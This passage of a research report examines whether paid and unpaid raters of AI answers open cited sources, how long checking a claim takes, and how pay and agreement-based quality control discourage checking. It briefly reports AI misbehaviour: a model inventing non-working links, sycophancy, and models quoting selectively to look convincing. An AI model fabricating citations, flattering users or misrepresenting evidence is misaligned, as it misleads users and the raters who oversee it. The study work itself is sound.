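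In the 2026 survey, the most common reason chatbot users gave for clicking through to sources was to get more detail (51%), but 44% said they wanted to verify facts and 43% to learn about the source. In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they clicked often, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The Reuters Institute takes this difference as a sign that people use the links to read further rather than to check the answer, though it adds that people may come to trust AI answers because they click and find that the sources match.

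This seems to contradict Ding and colleagues' experiment, where people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had hovered over. Both could be true, because the survey covered AI answers in general, while participants in the experiment rated one answer at a time. Someone who trusts AI answers on the whole may still open a source for the few that look wrong.

### What user rates say about raters

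Raters have more reason than ordinary users to open sources, because they have to give a verdict, often on a question they did not choose and know little about. A user who asks when a shop closes may already know roughly what the answer should be, or may not mind if it is slightly wrong. The user rates are therefore not an estimate of how often raters open sources.

Annotators could in principle open fewer sources than ordinary users do, because an annotator paid per task loses money by spending ten minutes on a source, while a curious user loses only time.

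The user rates show that few people open a link just because it is there. Annotators are also users in their own time and probably bring the same habits to work, so a company that wants them to open sources can't rely on citations alone.

Ordinary users' click rates are most relevant to people who rate answers while using a product, for example by pressing a thumbs-up button. These raters are unpaid and have no instructions, and most of them probably read the answer as any other user would. But people who leave a rating may be unusually careful or unusually annoyed, and none of the browsing studies recorded both clicks and ratings of individual answers.

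## What is known about source checking by paid annotators?

No company that pays annotators to judge AI answers appears to have published how often they open the sources those answers cite. The best-documented annotation projects describe the annotators, their instructions and how often they agreed with each other, but not how often they opened sources. The experiments on Prolific and Mechanical Turk logged clicks with ordinary web software, so the figure would be easy to collect.

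Without click records, the design of the task is the best guide to whether annotators opened the sources. Some projects show the relevant passage beside the claim, so there is nothing to open. Others give annotators a link and either require them to open it or let them decide.

The most detailed accounts date from 2021 to 2023. Nakano and colleagues describe the annotation for WebGPT, and Menick and colleagues describe it for their quoting model, GopherCite. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes it for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) covers an early Anthropic assistant without web search.

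| Project | What annotators saw | Looking beyond the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues, WebGPT | Extracts from the sources, with each answer | Not required |
| Menick and colleagues, GopherCite | One quote and the title of its page | Not allowed |
| Glaese and colleagues, Sparrow | Up to 500 characters from a web page | Not required |
| Liu and colleagues, four AI search engines | A link for each citation | Required |
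| Bai and colleagues, Anthropic's assistant | Two answers, with any links the model wrote | Optional |

### When the passage is on the screen

WebGPT's annotators had good conditions for careful reading. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they lost no money by reading slowly, and they took about ten minutes on average to compare two answers. The instructions listed five things to weigh in the overall verdict, with unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question.

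However, the data contain little record of this reading. Marking the support for each claim was usually optional, so an annotator could submit most comparisons with only a verdict. OpenAI also surveyed contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks and asked them whether they had found any shortcuts for working faster. The paper gives their ratings of the job but not their answers to that question.

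GopherCite's annotators had even less reason to look beyond the evidence they were shown. The interface hid the web address of the quoted page, and the instructions told annotators to use only the information in front of them and to assume that Wikipedia was always correct. The instructions also listed "Answers which make you read less are better" as a secondary reason for preferring an answer, with shorter evidence as the example.

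There is a good argument for this restriction. The reward model also received only the quote, not the whole page, because the team wanted it to have the same information as the annotators. If annotators had opened the page and rejected an answer because of something further down, the reward model could not have learned the reason, and the label would have looked like noise.

Menick and colleagues also ran a comparison that incidentally shows whether annotators read the passages. They showed annotators the known correct answers to 115 questions, pairing each answer with different pieces of supposed evidence. An annotator who ignored the evidence would have approved the answer every time.

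| Evidence shown with the correct answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A paragraph that a person had chosen | 83.5% |
| The sentence most similar to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| The first sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| A random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

Ratings collapsed when the evidence was irrelevant, so these annotators clearly did read it. The percentages count the majority verdict of three annotators, which could hide some carelessness by individuals. If each annotator had independently approved a random sentence with probability $q$, the chance of a majority approving it would be

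$$3q^2 - 2q^3$$

This equals 3.5% when $q$ is about 11%. The real rate of careless approvals was probably lower, since some articles were so short that a random sentence could contain the answer.

This is the best published evidence that paid annotators compare claims with sources. But a random sentence is easy to reject at a glance, so the result doesn't show that annotators would notice a wrong date in an otherwise relevant passage. The annotators were also a select group. The team admitted only people who agreed with the researchers' ratings at least 85% of the time, and only 24 of 100 candidates passed in the first round of recruitment.

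Annotators who see only a quoted passage can't tell what the rest of the page says. Suppose a page says that most guidebooks date the opening of the Harrow Bridge to 1931, then explains in the next paragraph why the guidebooks are wrong. A model could quote only the first sentence, and a careful annotator would mark the 1931 date as supported. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages this because it rewards a model for references that annotators will find convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly.

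Sparrow's annotators were especially exposed to the problem because they saw only one fragment of up to 500 characters, or about 80 words. They marked an answer as supported if the fragment convinced them that the answer was correct. They judged 78% of the best Sparrow version's 220 answers with evidence to be both plausible and supported.

In the Sparrow project, paid annotators judged whether the evidence supported Sparrow's claims, and some of the researchers checked whether the claims were true. The researchers used outside sources to fact-check 200 conversations, half with Sparrow and half with an earlier model that showed no evidence. They rated around 80% of Sparrow's answers as true or mostly true.

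The Sparrow study may also help explain why people skip sources. Before showing any answer, the researchers asked annotators whether the AI should search the internet to support its reply. In about 7% of 631 cases, annotators said yes but Sparrow gave no evidence. After reading the reply, they decided about half the time that evidence would not be useful after all. A fluent answer may make a source seem unnecessary, but this interpretation rests on only about 20 cases, and the annotators may have misjudged the question at first.

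### When annotators must open the link

The clearest published case of required checking is the study of four AI search engines by Liu and colleagues. Their 34 annotators were Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a paid qualification test, in which they read the guidelines, evaluated five answers and received individual feedback. Annotation of each answer had three steps:

1. Rate how fluent and useful the answer is, with its citations hidden.
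2. Remove any sentences that don't need a source, such as questions to the user.
3. Open each citation and judge whether it gives full, partial or no support to its sentence.

The researchers paid $1 for each answer with citations and $0.38 for each answer without. The average answer took about four minutes, so the pay came to roughly their target of $15 an hour.

One of their examples shows why the third step matters. An AI answer stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, and it cited a NASA page titled "NASA's Webb Confirms Its First Exoplanet". The page reports that researchers used the telescope to confirm that a planet exists, not that it took the first picture of one. But the title looks right, so anyone who hovered over the link would probably have been satisfied.

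Annotators pasted in supporting sentences, as required, for 99.5% of the statements that had full or partial support. In the few exceptions, the evidence was often an image or something else they could not copy. The open rate for all these supported statements must therefore have been close to 100%.

However, a verdict of "no support" did not require a pasted sentence, so an annotator in a hurry could have chosen it without opening anything. The researchers paid a fixed amount per completed task, which gave annotators some reason to do this. On average, about a quarter of citations failed to support their sentence, and the pasted text can't be used to confirm that annotators opened those pages.

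Agreement between annotators suggests that they rarely judged citations without checking the sources. Three annotators independently judged the same 250 answers, and any two of them agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence. An annotator who rejected citations without looking would often have disagreed with colleagues who had found the relevant passage.

Before they saw any citations, annotators rated YouChat's answers the most useful of the four products. When they checked the citations, they found that only 11.1% of YouChat's sentences were fully supported, partly because some answers cited nothing. For the other three products, the figure was between 58.7% and 68.7%.

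Liu and colleagues found a negative correlation between how useful a search engine's answers are and how accurate its citations are, but they believe a search engine can achieve both. Their study shows that a company can get paid annotators to check sources thoroughly if the task requires it and the pay covers the time. It provides little evidence of how many would have opened the links by choice.

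### When annotators may ignore the link

The only published evidence on whether annotators open links when they aren't required to comes from Anthropic's 2022 assistant, and it suggests that they often didn't. Annotators chatted with the model and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. Bai and colleagues told them that "lying isn't helpful" but otherwise let them use their own intuitions. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and they report that annotators often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work.

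A dead link is one of the easiest errors to find, since it takes one click. An annotator who clicked would have learned that the model had probably invented the address, which is a good reason to choose the other response. Most likely, many annotators never clicked the links.

The observation is still weak evidence for any particular open rate. The paper does not report how often annotators made this choice, and some may have found the dead link and preferred the response anyway because the rest of it was better. The links also differed from modern citations because the model had no search engine and wrote the addresses from memory, and annotators may not have treated them as sources to check.

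Anthropic's selection of annotators did little to favor people who check sources. The researchers chose people for the quality and variety of their conversations, assuming that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter them by the accuracy of their labels. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid per task. Contractors on Upwork, a freelancing site where Anthropic could easily pay by the hour, worked more slowly.

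A small number of people can produce most of the labels. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their workers, about 20 had produced some 80% of the data. For WebGPT, five contractors produced about half of the data, which included comparisons and examples of people using the browser.

This concentration matters because people vary so much in how often they open sources. In the Theta experiment, about 15% of participants opened a source every time they could. If annotators were similar, a group of five would have a 44% chance of including no such person, and a group of 20 would have a 4% chance. Two companies with identical instructions could therefore get very different open rates just because they hired different people. Annotators may well differ from Prolific participants, but nobody has published the data that would show it.

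### When the instructions forbid checking

Some projects have told annotators not to follow links. When Menick and colleagues compared GopherCite's answers with popular answers from Reddit, both kinds of answer included links. They told annotators not to visit the linked pages but let them consider how reliable each page seemed from its address or title. This encourages annotators to treat a respectable-looking link as evidence, and the NASA example shows that this judgment can be wrong.

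In WebGPT's comparison with Reddit, a similar ban affected only the Reddit answers that contained links, because the team had removed the model's references. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that the ban could have biased contractors against those answers.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) is a study of models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers had crowd workers compare answers about 266 common misconceptions, with five judgments for each, and told them not to check facts in any external source. These 1,330 comparisons show what people prefer when they judge answers by the text alone.

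A ban on checking makes the data easier to interpret, since everyone judges the same text. It also means that a low open rate can result from the designer's choice rather than the annotator's. Glaese and colleagues note that the developers of SeeKeR, another chatbot that searched the web, did not show evaluators the retrieved text, so the evaluators could not have checked it.

### Agreement as a substitute for click records

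Most of these projects report how often annotators agreed, which might seem to indicate how carefully they checked. Comparing the figures requires an adjustment for guessing, because two people choosing at random between two answers agree half the time, and between three answers a third of the time. If $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected from guessing, the adjusted score is

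$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

It is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Project | Agreement | Expected from guessing | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | 74% with researchers | 50% | 0.48 |
| Glaese and colleagues | 67% between annotators | 33% | 0.51 |
| Bai and colleagues | About 63% with researchers | 50% | 0.26 |

Annotators who saw evidence beside the answers agreed about twice as much by this measure as those who saw only the answers. This fits Nakano and colleagues' argument that people can judge whether evidence supports a claim more consistently than whether the claim is true. But Anthropic's annotators could chat about any subject, and people can reasonably prefer different poems or advice. The projects also selected their annotators in different ways.

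Agreement between annotators can be high even when nobody checks the sources. Two annotators who both favor the longer, more confident answer will always agree, and both will be wrong whenever that answer is false. Test questions with known answers have a similar problem. Glaese and colleagues and Menick and colleagues both used such questions to screen out inattentive annotators, but the annotators could answer them from what was on the screen, so a good score doesn't show whether someone would follow a link.

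### What has replaced these procedures

AI models now do part of the work that annotators did in 2022. In an early step, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used AI feedback to train its assistant to be harmless but still relied on human labels to train it to be helpful. A broken or misleading citation makes an answer less helpful, so people probably still judged the sources after this change.

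The leading companies don't publish how they divide that judgment between people and AI models, so it is unclear how much of it people still do. If annotators rarely open cited sources, that could affect most of the companies' training data or very little of it.

Using AI graders does not remove the problem, because a grader can judge whether a source supports a claim only if it receives the source. GopherCite's reward model received no more of the source than the quote. A grader that receives an answer and a list of web addresses but cannot load the pages is in the same position as an annotator who opens none of them. One that receives the full pages could check every citation, though it might still misread the text.

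Research projects from 2025 and 2026, such as *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* and *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, have often kept the source text on annotators' screens. These projects measured how well AI systems use sources, so their designers had good reason to make checking easy.

Commercial annotation may be quite different. Its annotators may have to judge answers with ten or more links each, and a company that wanted every link checked would have to pay for the time.

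## How long does it take to check a claim against its source?

People take about ten seconds to three minutes to compare one claim with its source. The shortest times come from projects that split answers into fragments of a few words and supplied the right page. The longest come from a project where people looked through up to ten web pages for each claim. Most of these people were annotators, but they worked on research projects, not on a company's training data.

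### Where the time goes

A rater who checks every claim in an answer needs roughly this much time:

$$T = R + p\,\ell + n\,(f + c)$$

Here $R$ is the time to read the answer, $p$ is the number of different pages it cites, and $\ell$ is the time to load a page and get past any obstacle, such as a login. For each of the $n$ claims, the rater also needs time $f$ to find the passage and time $c$ to decide whether it supports the claim. If an answer about the Harrow Bridge cites one page for three claims, the rater loads the page once but finds three passages.

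Cited pages usually load in seconds, but some take much longer and others never open. Researchers often exclude such pages, so their timings can underestimate how long ordinary citations take to check. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had annotators check claims from AI answers about misleading information on Japanese social media. They told the annotators not to use pages that required a login or payment. They also removed links to PDF files, because searching documents dozens of pages long would have cost too much.

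Finding the passage that supports a claim takes longer when the source is longer. Suppose a rater reads a 2,000-word page from the top at 360 words a minute, which is fast. If the passage is equally likely to be anywhere on the page, the rater reaches it after 2.8 minutes on average. If the page has no such passage, the rater has to read to the end, which takes 5.6 minutes. Unsupported claims, which checks are meant to catch, therefore take the longest to check.

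In practice people skim or search for a keyword, so checking time grows much more slowly than page length. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) timed six Mechanical Turk annotators who judged whether sources supported AI-written summaries and answers. One system cited whole documents, and the other highlighted only the relevant parts. Both showed the text inside the interface, so the annotators had no pages to load. The table gives the length of the cited text in tokens (pieces of words). A thousand tokens is about 750 English words.

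| | Cited text per sentence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, whole documents | 844 tokens | 47 seconds |
| Summaries, highlighted parts | 75 tokens | 22 seconds |
| Answers, whole documents | 2,153 tokens | 59 seconds |
| Answers, highlighted parts | 48 tokens | 35 seconds |

Highlighting made the cited text 11 times shorter for summaries and 45 times shorter for answers, but saved about 25 seconds in both cases. Raters spent the remaining 22 to 35 seconds reading the claim and a short passage and judging whether the passage supported the claim. These times are probably per sentence, because the researchers paid $2 for each whole summary or answer checked against full documents, which is ten minutes' work at their target rate of $12 an hour.

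*Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019) more directly separates the time spent finding evidence from the time spent comparing a claim with it. Doctors took an average of 2.54 minutes to answer a question from a trial report and mark the evidence. Other people then verified the answer and the evidence. This took about one minute per question, based on their pay of 27 cents per question and $16.25 an hour. Finding the answer therefore probably took more than half of the doctors' time. Annotators for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* also spent most of their time locating evidence.

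Some projects limit how long annotators search. The Czech fact-checking project *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) asked annotators to spend at most three minutes looking for evidence on each claim, and let them answer "not enough information" if they found none. A limit makes the time per claim predictable, but "not enough information" can then mean either that the sources lacked the evidence or that the annotator ran out of time.

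### Measured times per claim

The fastest annotators judged very small pieces of text. In *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), people judged about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. Each question came with a Wikipedia page containing the answer, and a typical answer had about four claims of a few words each. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), three freelance fact-checkers took three to five minutes to check a paragraph averaging 21 separate facts, or 9 to 14 seconds per fact.

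*FActScore* (2023) describes a similar task, in which freelancers compared AI-written biographies with Wikipedia. The paper reports a cost of $4 per biography and pay of $15 to $25 an hour, which implies 10 to 16 minutes per biography. The biographies contained 34 facts on average, so each fact took an estimated 17 to 28 seconds. The $4 may also cover splitting the text into facts, in which case the checking was faster.

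These times are much shorter than those from Slobodkin and colleagues mostly because they are per fact rather than per sentence. The biographies contained about four facts per sentence, so at 9 to 14 seconds per fact, a sentence would take roughly 40 to 60 seconds. That is close to the 47 to 59 seconds that Slobodkin's annotators needed with whole documents. Annotators who check many facts about one subject also become familiar with the source, whereas a rater whose six citations lead to six websites has to start again each time.

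People take longer when they have to search through more text. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people from Prolific whether claims were true or false. Each group had 16 participants, and each participant saw 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to judge.

| What participants saw | Time per claim | Correct overall | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
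|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 2.53 minutes | 73% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 1.01 minutes | 74% | 35% |

The paragraphs totaled about 1,900 words, which would take more than five minutes to read even at 360 words a minute. Participants must have skipped much of the text, probably using the keywords the researchers had highlighted. The explanation saved a minute and a half per claim because people could skip the evidence, but they did worse than guessing when the explanation was wrong. A third group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation and took 2.7 minutes, so the explanation did not make reading the evidence any faster. The accuracy figures are for a mid-2023 version of ChatGPT, but people probably still need about as long to search ten paragraphs.

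In *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), experts in 32 fields evaluated AI answers to questions they had written themselves. They took an average of 13.83 minutes per answer, and answers had an average of 5.79 claims, so each claim took about 2.4 minutes. In that time, besides checking the citation, they judged whether the claim was true, relevant and in need of a citation, rated how reliable the source was, and rewrote the claim if necessary. They opened the source page only if the answer gave just a link. Otherwise they judged support from a passage on the screen.

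The longest and most recent time comes from Niwa and colleagues, whose three professional annotators took an average of 3.0 minutes per claim, based on 5,856 judgments and 294 hours of work. They had up to ten web pages for each claim and stopped as soon as they could decide. They also recorded the passage they had used and how important the claim was to the question. For 29% of the claims, the pages did not settle whether the claim was true, so the annotators would normally have gone through all of them. These claims probably took longer than three minutes, which would leave less than 20 seconds for each of ten pages.

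Three minutes is probably too high an estimate for checking an ordinary citation, which points to one page instead of ten. It could be too low for a citation to a scientific paper, because Niwa and colleagues removed the PDFs.

In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked 60 people from Prolific to check whole AI-written summaries of basketball games against a table of statistics. Each summary had an even chance of containing a planted error, such as 38 points instead of 37. Participants took 2.50 minutes per summary, or 1.98 minutes when they could hover over a number to see where it came from in the table. They were equally likely to spot the errors either way. Looking up the numbers therefore took at least half a minute, and most of the time went on other things, such as reading the summary.

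| Study | People | Evidence they used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* | 3 freelance fact-checkers | Not specified here | 9–14 seconds per fact |
| Dentan and colleagues | Annotators | One Wikipedia page | About 10 seconds per fragment |
| *FActScore* | Freelance annotators | Wikipedia | 17–28 seconds per fact, estimated from cost |
| Slobodkin and colleagues | 6 Mechanical Turk annotators | Text on the screen | 22–59 seconds, probably per sentence |
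| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | 60 Prolific participants | A table of statistics | 2.0–2.5 minutes per summary |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Experts in 32 fields | Passages or links | 2.4 minutes per claim, including other ratings |
| Si and colleagues | 16 Prolific participants | Ten paragraphs on the screen | 2.5 minutes per claim |
| Niwa and colleagues | 3 professional annotators | Up to ten web pages | 3.0 minutes per claim |

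None of these studies measured how long a rater takes to open one cited page and check one claim against it. One minute is a reasonable guess for an easy page, and it is roughly how much longer participants in the Theta experiment spent on answers whose sources they opened.

### How much time a rating task allows

Some rating tasks leave no time for checking sources. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues had 420 people from Prolific compare pairs of answers of about 250 words. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model writes its answer from documents that a search system has found. People wrote some of the answers and an AI model wrote the others, all with citations.

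The participants spent about 1 minute 40 seconds on each pair of answers, as a session of 15 pairs took 25 minutes on average. They judged each pair on seven criteria, such as which answer was easier to follow, which went into more detail and which was better overall, so each judgment took about 14 seconds. The paper's summary table gives about 0.6 minutes per judgment, but this is probably a mistake. At that rate, a pair would have taken 4.2 minutes and a session more than an hour. The $5.50 paid for a session also matches 25 minutes at the stated rate of $13.20 an hour.

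The participants apparently did not see the sources, since each item consisted of a topic and two answers. The researchers deliberately left out two criteria, factual correctness and consistency with the sources, because judging them would have required comparing the answers with the cited documents in detail. Reading two 250-word answers at 360 words a minute takes 83 seconds, which leaves 17 seconds for all seven judgments. The AI-written answers cited 9.2 documents on average, so a pair cited about 18. Checking those at one minute each would have taken 11 times as long as the 100 seconds the participants spent on a pair.

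Other projects allowed more time. Nakano and colleagues' annotators spent about ten minutes on a comparison, and Liu and colleagues' pay rates imply that they allowed about two and a half minutes for judging all the citations in an answer. For an answer with six citations, that would be 25 seconds each, about as long as Slobodkin's annotators needed when the relevant words were already highlighted.

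### Two answers with six citations each

Suppose a rater is choosing the better of two answers about the Harrow Bridge, each with six citations. If every check takes one minute, checking all the citations takes twelve minutes. Reading the answers and choosing between them, at the pace of Gienapp and colleagues' participants, adds less than two minutes. A rater who checks every citation would finish about four comparisons an hour, compared with 36 for a rater who checks none.

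The result depends heavily on the time per check and the number of citations. The last column is for two answers with ten citations each, and ten is the low end of the medians in *Sources of Truth*.

| Time per check | Similar conditions | 12 citations | 20 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | Highlighted passages on the screen | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 47 seconds | Whole documents on the screen | 9 minutes | 16 minutes |
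| 1 minute | An easy page behind a link | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 2.5 minutes | Ten paragraphs to search | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 3 minutes | Up to ten web pages to search | 36 minutes | 60 minutes |

WebGPT's annotators spent ten minutes on a comparison, so only the fastest checks would leave much time for anything else. Raters save a little time when several citations lead to the same page. If the twelve citations led to six pages and each page took ten seconds to load, the rater would save one minute out of twelve. The rater would save more time by already knowing the page when looking for the second passage.

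Checking every claim would also be expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid each annotator about $2.50 per claim, so twelve claims would cost $30 per annotator. Lambert puts the usual cost of a human preference at a dollar or more.

### Checking only some of the citations

A rater with less time could check a few citations chosen at random. If $b$ of the twelve citations fail to support their claims and the rater checks $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one failure is

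$$1 - \binom{12-b}{k} \Big/ \binom{12}{k}$$

In Liu and colleagues' study of products from early 2023, about a quarter of citations failed. At that rate, three out of twelve would fail. The table compares this with a case in which only one fails.

| Citations checked | Time at one minute each | Finds a failure if 1 of 12 fails | Finds a failure if 3 of 12 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 minutes | 17% | 45% |
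| 4 | 4 minutes | 33% | 75% |
| 6 | 6 minutes | 50% | 91% |
| 12 | 12 minutes | 100% | 100% |

A small sample works well when many citations are bad, but as AI systems cite more accurately, raters have to check more citations to find a failure.

Finding a failure is also easier than deciding which answer is better. Suppose two answers have six citations each, one with a single bad citation and the other with two, and the rater checks two citations in each. The rater will find more failures in the worse answer 42% of the time, the same number in both 44% of the time, and more failures in the better answer 13% of the time. Four minutes of checking would often leave the rater with no evidence either way, or with evidence for the wrong answer. If one answer had three bad citations and the other none, the rater would find the difference 80% of the time with the same four checks.

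Checking only the most important claims is another way to save time. Niwa and colleagues found that 25% of the claims in their AI answers directly addressed the question, while most of the rest added related information. An answer had 11.3 claims on average, so one annotator would need about 34 minutes to check them all, but only eight to nine minutes to check the direct ones. However, only 70 of the 250 claims that the annotators found to be false were direct. A rater who checked only the direct claims would miss 72% of the errors, though the missed errors would matter less to someone who only wanted the answer to the question.

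### Long research reports

AI systems that search the web for many minutes can write reports with dozens of citations, and fully checking one could take hours. *RefVerifier* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to check whether a scientific manuscript's references support its claims. For a sense of scale, the manuscripts in its live runs had a median of 39 references and 60.5 claims to check.

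Checking a report with about 60 claims would take a person one hour at one minute per claim, or three hours at Niwa and colleagues' figure of three minutes. Comparing two such reports would take two to six hours. The experts in Malaviya and colleagues' study, who were among the slowest and most careful raters described here, spent only about 14 minutes on an answer.

The sources in a research report may also be slower to check than ordinary web pages, since many are PDFs of scientific papers. Fetching them can be slow even for software. *RefVerifier* took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, and fetching the references usually took more than 65% of that time because of PDF downloads and limits on access to outside databases.

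A company could divide a long report among several annotators, or pay annotators for each claim they check, as Niwa and colleagues did. Somebody would then have to combine the results into one preference, since no single annotator would have checked the whole report.

If one rater has to judge both reports alone, sampling is the only practical option, but it is imprecise. Suppose each report has 60 claims, with 15 unsupported in one and 9 in the other. A rater who spends 20 minutes checking ten random claims in each would find more unsupported claims in the worse report 62% of the time, the same number in both 20% of the time, and more in the better report 18% of the time.

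## Does checking fall when raters must work fast, and why?

Raters probably open fewer sources when they must work fast. The incentive to skip checks is easy to calculate, annotators have complained for years about having too little time, and in experiments people under time pressure accept more of an AI's wrong advice. But no published study seems to have measured how many sources the same kind of rater opens with and without a tight deadline.

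### What a check costs the rater

Suppose a company pays annotators $1 for each comparison of two answers, and a comparison takes three minutes if the annotator opens no sources. The annotator earns $20 an hour. If the two answers contain twelve citations in total and each takes a minute to check, checking them all makes the comparison take 15 minutes, and the annotator earns $4 an hour.

| Citations checked | Time per comparison | Comparisons per hour | Earnings per hour |
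|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 minutes | 20 | $20 |
| 1 | 4 minutes | 15 | $15 |
| 3 | 6 minutes | 10 | $10 |
| 12 | 15 minutes | 4 | $4 |

Even one check cuts earnings by a quarter. An annotator who cares only about money should therefore check when

$$d \times s \times F > w \times t$$

Here $d$ is the chance that checking changes the label, $s$ is the chance that the company notices the difference, and $F$ is what the annotator loses if it does. The annotator earns $w$ per hour without checks, and checking takes time $t$.

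At $20 an hour, the twelve minutes an annotator spends on twelve checks are worth $4. Suppose those checks would change the label in one comparison out of five, and the company reviews one label in twenty closely enough to notice a mistake. Checking then pays only if a noticed mistake would cost the annotator more than $400.

That is almost a week's pay for many annotators. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, presents a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers, many of whom rate AI output. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435. Employers had suspended 31% of the respondents at some point, usually without pay, so losses of this size do happen. But 86% said the requirements for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear. Someone who fears an unexplained suspension might check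 more than we would expect from the arithmetic, or might work faster in case raters are suspended for being slow.

Checking a single doubtful claim costs 33 cents, and if the check has a 10% chance of changing the label, the penalty needs to exceed only about $67 to make it worthwhile. The formula therefore predicts that annotators will check a few suspicious claims and skip the rest. It also predicts less checking as AI answers improve. If the twelve checks changed the label in only one comparison out of twenty, the penalty would have to exceed $1,600.

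Hourly pay removes the cost of a slow check only if the company pays for all the time it takes. In the same survey, 69% of workers had to meet average estimated times, which are targets for how long each task should take. One worker at Telus, a company that supplies raters to Google, said that a rater who took ten minutes on a five-minute task was paid for five. Under that rule, raters are in effect paid by the task. A former worker for Outlier, an AI training platform, said tasks that ran past their maximum time expired and paid nothing. If such a task paid $20 and had a one-hour limit, an extra minute of checking would cost the worker 33 cents in the middle of the hour, but $20 if it pushed the task past the limit.

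### How quality control can discourage checking

A company can time every task, but it can notice wrong labels only on the tasks it reviews. An annotator who skips the checks will therefore always look faster than one who checks carefully, and has only a small chance of looking careless.

Reviewing labels is also expensive, because somebody has to find the right answer. A cheaper method is to have several annotators judge the same answers and score each annotator by how often they agree with the others. Suppose three annotators compare two answers about the Harrow Bridge. Answer A is longer and more confident, but its source does not support the date it gives. Two annotators choose A without opening any sources. The third opens the source, chooses B, and gets the lowest score.

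How much this costs a careful annotator depends on how many colleagues check. Let $m$ be the share who do, and assume that everyone who checks reaches the same label and everyone who doesn't also reaches the same label. Checking then changes the chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague by

$$d\,(2m - 1)$$

Checking sources raises an annotator's agreement with colleagues only if more than half of those colleagues also check. If 26% of them checked (the open rate per answer in the Theta experiment) and checking changed the label in one comparison out of five, an annotator who checked would agree with colleagues about ten percentage points less often than one who didn't. Real annotators disagree for many other reasons, which would shrink the gap but not reverse it.

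Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, each rater can either make an effort to get useful information about an item or glance at a surface feature that everyone sees and that is unrelated to quality, as when students grade each other's essays by length or grammar. They show that no payment rule based only on the raters' own reports can guarantee that honest effort is the most profitable arrangement for everyone, unless the designer already knows how the raters' information is related. Raters who all follow the surface feature agree perfectly and save the effort. In an AI answer, a row of numbered citations could be such a feature.

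Their remedy is for a trusted evaluator to judge a random sample of items. Raters earn a reward for matching that evaluator on the sample and a fixed payment for everything else. This rule needs fewer trusted judgments than rules that also score raters on their agreement with one another. The rule would reward source checking only if the trusted evaluator had opened the sources too.

Gold items work in a similar way, since the company already knows the correct label. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a company that can inspect only a sample of an annotator's labels and pays a bonus if the sample passes a statistical test. Under this model, gold items should have a clearly correct answer and look like ordinary tasks. Both conditions are hard to meet for citations. People can often disagree about whether a page supports a claim, and a gold item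 doesn't test whether annotators open links if they can answer it from the screen, as they could in the Sparrow and GopherCite projects.

Evidence on how people respond to agreement scoring is mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers played a simple game that paid them for matching each other. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while people with no such incentive often told the truth. But players had many rounds to learn, and telling the truth took no effort. Gao and colleagues mention three other studies in which people reported truthfully under similar schemes. The schemes may also work less well for borderline judgments. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that rules which reward honesty when raters see an item as simply good or bad can fail when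 raters have degrees of belief, because someone close to undecided may gain by misreporting. Raters would often be close to undecided about a citation that half supports its claim.

### What annotators say about deadlines

The best evidence about real annotators comes from journalists and the workers themselves. Most of it concerns people who rate Google's products for outside contractors.

*Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, a 2023 Bloomberg report by Alba, described documents that gave raters as little as three minutes to audit an answer from Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. Under the guidelines, raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and did not need to do a rigorous fact check to judge helpfulness. So they might have opened few sources even with plenty of time. Ed Stackhouse, a rater who had complained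 to Congress about the pace, said an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this and said his employer, Appen, was responsible for performance reviews.

A year later, Fortune (2024) published a Google search rater's first-person account of checking AI-generated search results by googling them. The rater had a few minutes for each, "less time than it takes to do the job right".

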